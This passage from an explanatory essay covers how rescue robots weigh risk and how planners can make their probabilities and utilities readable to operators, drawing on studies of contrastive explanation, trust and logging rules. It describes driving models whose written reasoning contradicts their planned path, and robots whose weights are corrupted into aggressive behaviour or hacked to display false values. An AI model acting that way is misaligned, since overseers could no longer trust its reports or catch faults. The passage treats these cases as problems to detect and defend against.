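Warning is worthwhile once p is above 0.025%, but dragging the person is better than warning only when p is above about 15%. Between those figures, the robot should shout without touching the person, or ask them if there is time.

False alarms mean that a robot can rarely be confident an emergency is real. Suppose a robot sees one real emergency in every 1,000 hours on watch and never misses one. At ProAgent's lower rate of 0.04 unneeded responses a minute, it would raise 2,400 false alarms for each real one, so about 0.04% of its alarms would be real. That probability is just high enough to justify a shout but far too low to justify force. At 0.18 a minute, the probability falls to about 0.009%, which is too low to justify even a shout. Rates in ordinary life may differ from those on test videos, but a robot should check again before it touches anyone.

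Frequent false alarms also make the robot's warnings less effective. If people learned to ignore the robot, so that a shout raised the chance of survival by 4 percentage points instead of 40, the threshold for shouting would rise to 0.25%.

Stepping in can also hurt people elsewhere. If dragging the person back delayed the air delivery enough to cut the trapped worker's chance by 10 points, the penalty for dragging would rise from 3 to 13, and dragging would be better than a warning only when p is above about 65%. The robot would face the same conflict as the simulated rescue vehicles that stopped for other victims on the way.

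Designers may also want to count an injury that the robot causes more heavily than one it fails to prevent. If they count it five times as heavily, dragging carries a 15-point penalty and beats a warning only above about 75%. Malle and Scheutz's participants blamed a mechanical robot slightly more for standing by, which gives little support for such a weight. Chen and Xie's participants were less willing to let engineers program a sacrifice, which gives it more support.

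The calculation also assumes that the person at the edge wants help. They may be a rescuer who knows the risk and is lowering a rope to someone below. A warning lets the rescuer choose to stay, but dragging them away overrides that choice and could kill the person on the rope.

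## Making the calculation readable to people

An operator can judge a proposed route only by looking for mistakes. To find them, the operator needs to see the options the planner considered, the estimated probability of each outcome, the source of those estimates, the penalties or limits the planner applied, and what would have changed the choice.

If the probabilities in the invented rescue came from 40 simulated trips on each route, using a map made before the collapse, the report would look like this.

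| What a person needs | Entry for the rescue |
|---|---|
| Options considered | Short corridor, long way round, stay out |
| Probabilities, short corridor | 55% clean delivery, 20% delivery with damage, 25% robot lost |
| Probabilities, long way round | 60% clean delivery, 5% delivery with damage, 5% robot lost, 30% too late |
| Source of the probabilities | 40 simulated trips per route, on a map from before the collapse |
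| Utilities, set by the owners | Clean delivery 100, delivery with damage 80, too late 0, robot lost −60 |
| Rule and result | Highest expected value: short corridor 56, long way 61, stay out 0 |
| What would change the choice | Short corridor if the penalty for loss is below 35 or the corridor's chance of loss is below about 22%; stay out if the penalty is above 1,280 |

Each entry is open to a different objection. An operator who knows of an old ventilation shaft will notice that it is missing from the options, a mining engineer will question the map, and the worker's family may dispute the 60 points.

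Operators need to know how the probabilities were estimated as well as what they are. The corridor destroyed the robot in 10 of 40 simulated trips, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 40%, with 95% confidence. The corridor is the better route only if its rate is below 22%, so 40 trips are too few to tell which route to prefer. The long way destroyed the robot in 2 of 40 trips, which is consistent with a rate from about 1% to 17%, so that route might exceed a 10% limit. An operator who sees only "25%" and "5%" would not see this uncertainty, and even these ranges assume that the simulator models the mine accurately.

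### Why not the short corridor?

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of robot explanations by Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), notes that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A contrastive explanation compares the robot's choice with a specific alternative. According to *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), understanding this contrast matters more to people than probabilities or complete lists of causes.

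The robot takes the long way under three of the rules in the earlier sections, but the reason it avoids the short corridor is different under each rule.

| Rule | Answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Over 100 trips, the corridor would get air to the worker 10 more times but destroy 20 more robots. With a penalty of 60 points per robot, it scores 56 and the long way 61. | A penalty below 35, or a chance of loss in the corridor below about 22% |
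| Loss limit of 10% | The corridor destroys the robot on 25 trips in 100, and the owners allow 10. Its better chance of reaching the worker did not count. | A limit of 25% or more, or a chance of loss in the corridor of 10% or less |
| Average of the worst half | The worst 50 trips in 100 include 25 wrecks in the corridor and 5 on the long way. They average 12 points and 22 points. | The same figures as for expected value |

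Expected value and the worst-half rule have the same break-even points between routes because at least half the trips on each route end in a clean delivery. The best halves are therefore identical, and the routes can differ only in their worst halves. However, staying out becomes the best choice at a penalty of 280 under the worst-half rule and 1,280 under expected value.

An operator who gets the wrong one of the three answers will make mistakes. An answer gives the real reason for the robot's choice only if changing that reason would change the choice. Suppose the planner uses the 10% limit, but the screen shows the expected-value answer, with every number correct. The operator lowers the penalty to 20 points, which should make the corridor the better route, but the robot still takes the long way because the planner is still applying the 10% limit.

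*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) builds contrasts like these from the quantities the planner itself uses. For each objective, the method looks for another plan that does noticeably better on that objective while giving up as little as possible on the others. It then uses a fixed sentence pattern to say what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen and by how much, and that the improvement isn't worth it. In the rescue, the method would compare the long way with the corridor, which is better for the worker, and with staying out, which is better for the robot. The sentences leave out the relative weights that make an improvement "not worth" the loss, so the break-even figures in the table above are a useful addition.

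Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method online with 99 people. Each person received a set of priorities, such as $1 for every second of travel, and decided whether a robot's route through a building was the best for those priorities. Half the routes came from a robot with different priorities. Everyone saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half the participants also saw the contrasts. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with the contrasts, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper calls this "3.8 times more likely", but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The paper's fitted model implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question.

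| Information shown | Robot shares the participant's priorities | Robot has other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Route and expected results | 68% | 44% |
| The same, plus contrasts | 89% | 75% |

Without the contrasts, people who could see the expected results of a robot's route still missed wrong priorities more than half the time. Wrong priorities are the mistake an operator most needs to catch. However, the participants could use a calculator, and nobody was in danger.

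*Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) describes a robot that compares two valid plans and writes out how they differ, either to justify its choice or to let a person pick the plan it ranked lower.

### Real reasons and invented ones

A planner that works from a table can make its calculation readable by printing the table, because it stores probabilities and utilities as separate numbers. The models described earlier for damaged robots, which supply outcomes to a planner, also keep the two separate, even though they learn their estimates from data.

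A policy trained end to end, such as a vision-language-action model, has no such table. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the robot's movements match people's demonstrations or earn a high reward. No single value represents the chance that a roof will fall or the price of a robot, because training never required the policy to represent them separately. Marfil and colleagues conclude that the reasons for such behaviour are not accessible.

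Observers can't infer a robot's reasons from its choice alone. A robot that takes the long way may put the chance of loss in the corridor at 25% and the penalty at 60, or the chance at 40% and the penalty at 20. Both combinations favour the long way. An operator who has just heard that rescuers have propped up the roof needs to know which numbers the robot used, because the news matters more if the robot was overestimating the danger. Another robot may avoid the corridor only because nobody ever demonstrated driving through a narrow one.

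Many newer models write out their reasoning before they act, but people can't always rely on that text to understand the decision. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. In one of their driving scenes, a cyclist appears in the road. One model wrote that it should slow down, but planned a path that sped up. Another wrote that it would yield, but planned only to steer, not to brake.

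Foutter and colleagues looked at 200 driving scenes to see how further training on accurate paths changed a leading driving model. The model's paths often improved even where its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether each step from scene to path fits the one before. It compares the scene with the description, the description with the justification, the justification with the chosen manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre and the justification with the path. They used its output as a reward in training a driving model.

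On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the model had not trained, all its steps were consistent with each other in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its average path error was about 4% higher. Google's Gemini rated the consistency, and its ratings matched those of a majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the step.

All the models did poorly on the harder test, which used 66 scenes into which the researchers had edited a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist. The model trained for consistency recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in five scenes (7.6%), and the other models each did so in about three (4.5%). That difference is too small to show that the training helped.

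Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could choose a path first and then write a consistent story about it. A stricter test would change the written decision, for example from "keep lane" to "turn right", and check that the path turns right. The researchers describe this test but consider it generally impractical as a training target.

Another approach is to test what the policy itself does in a slightly different situation. Marfil and colleagues describe a method by Gjærum and others in which a simpler model works out a changed situation and feeds it to the original controller. The response shows how the controller actually behaves. In the mine, this could show that the robot enters the corridor when the picture shows props under the roof. It still wouldn't show how the robot weighs success against damage or shutdown. Marfil and colleagues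 also say the method suits low-level controllers, and choosing a rescue route is a much higher-level decision.

### How people use a robot's success rate

Accurate probabilities help only if people can use them. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and kept the answers of 101. Each person judged 16 household tasks, such as moving a pot from a sink to a stove, before watching a video of a robot attempting each one. The robot succeeded or failed in the video at random, according to its real success rate.

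Before each video, participants saw some combination of four facts: the robot's estimated success rate on the task, its most likely failure, its past success rate on a similar task, and a past failure on a similar task. The "estimates" were real test results that the researchers presented as the robot's own forecasts, so they were more accurate than a real robot's forecasts would be.

People felt better informed with each kind of fact, and most found all four useful. Higher success rates made them more comfortable with the robot, but descriptions of failures did not affect their comfort. Only the estimated success rate improved their predictions of the outcome, which were then right 61.9% of the time. The average success rate was about 66%, so predicting success every time would have been slightly more accurate. The researchers inferred the predictions from people's stated confidence and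 counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, which may have understated participants' accuracy.

Participants in the study also seem to have trusted the robot too much. When they were most confident that it would succeed, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%, or almost one failure in four attempts. The short corridor has a similar chance of delivery, 75%, and a failure there destroys the robot. An operator who saw only that percentage might feel sure of the corridor.

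Describing the likely failure would help because the two routes fail differently. All failures in the corridor are wrecks, while six in seven failures on the long way are late returns. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 14 people watched a real robot put soup cans on a shelf. Participants worried about what kind of failure might happen, and one asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone. Both studies used household tasks, so they give little evidence about decisions where lives are at stake.

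### Which steps to show first

An operator also needs to know what the robot is going to do. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, argue that reading out a plan from the first step to the last is inefficient, because the early steps often fit many plans. Their method starts with the steps that most increase the probability the listener assigns to the true plan.

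Suppose an operator thinks a robot is equally likely to take the corridor, take the long way or stay out of the mine. The message "The robot will enter the mine" eliminates the last option and raises the probability of the long way from 1/3 to 1/2. "The robot will turn into the north gallery" raises it to 1, because only the long way uses that gallery, so this message alone is enough to tell the operator the route.

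In a test of this method, 10 people watched a simulated warehouse robot that had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. At each stage, participants saw one more step of the plan and chose the robot's goal from three possibilities, or answered that they didn't know. When the most informative steps came first, 85% of answers were correct after about two steps, or 20% of the plan. Participants needed half the plan to do as well when they saw it backwards, and almost all of it when they saw it forwards. The sample is small, and the method shows people where the robot is going but doesn't help them judge whether it should go there.

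### Showing uncertainty to passers-by

Bystanders may see a robot hesitate without knowing why. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, placed a robot resembling a delivery robot on a university campus for 15.5 hours. When it stopped in front of a puddle full of leaves, a pair of lenses opened on top. Anyone who bent down to look saw the puddle highlighted on a screen, with a short text about the problem and a request for help. The screen showed no probabilities. The researchers drove the robot by remote control and staged its uncertainty.

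Individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times. Based on the researchers' counts of foot traffic, roughly 13,000 people must have walked past. Of 21 people who noticed the robot and left, nine hadn't realised that it needed help, and others thought it rude to touch someone else's property. A robot in a mine can't rely on strangers to notice when it is uncertain, so it should report its uncertainty to a named operator.

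In interviews afterwards, ten people trusted the robot more because it had shown uncertainty, six reported no real change, and one trusted it less. These answers don't show that the trust was justified. The remote-controlled robot had no real uncertainty to show and wasn't learning from people's help, though several thought it was. The participants also lost nothing if it got stuck.

Researchers still largely don't know whether displayed probabilities lead people to trust robots too much or too little. Yu and colleagues measured how trust changed but did not compare it with the robot's reliability. Sheidlower and colleagues say it is unclear whether people's trust would match a robot's true performance over time. Sukkerd and colleagues come closest to the right measure, because they scored people on whether they accepted good routes and rejected bad ones. They also combined correctness with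 confidence on a scale from −4 (confident and wrong) to 4 (confident and right), and contrasts raised the average score by 1.72 points. A test for rescue robots could show operators accurate, inflated and understated probabilities for the same routes and count how often they wrongly approved or refused a route in each case.

### One changed line

Printing the weights a robot gives to success, damage and shutdown also makes it easier to notice when they are wrong. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) showed how small a change can make them wrong. In its experiment, one humanoid robot stood in for a person and walked to one of two buttons without information about which was correct. A second humanoid robot had that information and could go to a button itself, point to one, or do nothing. Its program simulated each option and scored the result, as Winfield's earlier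 consequence engine did.

The score for either player depended on the final distance d, in metres, from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Someone standing at the wrong button scores about 0.08, while someone a metre away from it scores almost 1. The researchers then changed the line of code that decides whose score counts.

| Version | Score to maximise | "Person" heads for the wrong button | "Person" heads for the right button |
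|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The person's | Robot points to the right button | Robot does nothing |
| Competitive | The robot's own | Robot goes to the right button itself | Robot goes to the right button and blocks the person |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the wrong button |

All three versions predict what will happen equally well, so testing only their predictions would not reveal a difference. Someone who saw the aggressive robot do nothing might think it was being passive.

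The same could happen in the rescue. If a mistake turned the penalty for a lost robot into a reward of 60 points, the corridor would score 86 and the long way 67, so the robot would take the corridor. Someone watching might mistake this for courage, but someone reading the report would see "robot lost +60" and know that something was wrong.

Vanderelst and Winfield are more pessimistic, and doubt that it is wise to build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, because someone could corrupt it. To reduce the risk, they suggest fixing the settings so that neither users nor engineers can change them, encrypting them, or having the robot verify them with a secure server. But they expect determined hackers to get past such measures.

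These protections restrict who can change the weights a robot gives to success, damage and shutdown, but people can still be allowed to read them. Keeping the weights secret would make a fault harder to find. A hacked robot could display the old weights while using new ones, so the displayed weights have to come from the same stored values that the planner uses, and an independent program should recalculate some of the robot's choices from those values.

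### Before, during and after a mission

The operator doesn't have to read most of the report during an emergency. If a worker is running out of air, the operator may have only a minute, which may be too little time to read a table.

| When | Who reads it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Owners, operators, safety engineers | Prices, limits, break-even points, sources of the probabilities |
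| During | Operator | The chosen route, its closest rival, the chances of delivery and loss on each, and the one fact most likely to change the choice |
| After | Investigators, the family, designers | Everything the planner used at each decision, and every order from a person |

Before a mission, the owners can argue about whether the penalty should be 60 while no one is waiting for air. Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment suggests a way for operators to practise. Trainers could mix in routes from a planner with the wrong weights and record how many the operators reject.

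During the mission, the rescue needs only a few lines:

Long way: air arrives 65 times in 100, robot lost 5.

Short corridor: air arrives 75 times in 100, robot lost 25.

Corridor is better if its risk of loss is below 22 in 100.

The last line shows the operator what to find out. If rescuers have just propped up the roof, the operator can question the choice without working through the calculation. The display should also show where operator and robot disagree. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely operated ground robots, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator sees the ground through incomplete and delayed images, while the robot uses its own sensors on site, so the two can judge the same slope differently. The survey recommends measures that show the robot's confidence, flag possible disagreement, and help determine when an explanation or a change of control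 is needed.

There is little direct evidence that a short display works under pressure. Persiani and Hellström told their participants that speed would count, but guessing about a warehouse robot is very different from operating a robot in a rescue. If even three lines are too many, the operator has to rely on what people decided before the mission, which makes the pre-mission review more important.

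After the mission, investigators need the numbers the robot used to make its choice. If engineers rerun the planner a month later with an updated model, they may get a different probability of the roof collapsing and blame the operator for ignoring a warning that never appeared. The record should therefore include the sensor readings, the probabilities, the values assigned to the outcomes, the decision rule, the software version, the display the operator saw and the operator's reply, all timestamped.

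Standards and laws cover parts of this. IEEE 7001, a voluntary 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. The people who apply the standard choose the level. At the higher levels for users, a system must be able to explain on request why it just did something.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, although its duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. These systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the organisations that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and help users interpret its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to override or stop it. For some uses, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask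 for a clear explanation of the system's part in it. Whether a rescue robot counts as high-risk depends on its use and on what its software controls.

The EU's new machinery regulation adds a rule for machines whose behaviour keeps developing after they are sold. Software that performs a safety function in these machines must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the records must be available to the authorities for a year.

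Neither law requires a robot to list the weights it gives to success, damage and shutdown, or to explain why it rejected another route. A log from a policy trained end to end could record every image and movement without showing the worker's family how much the robot's survival counted.
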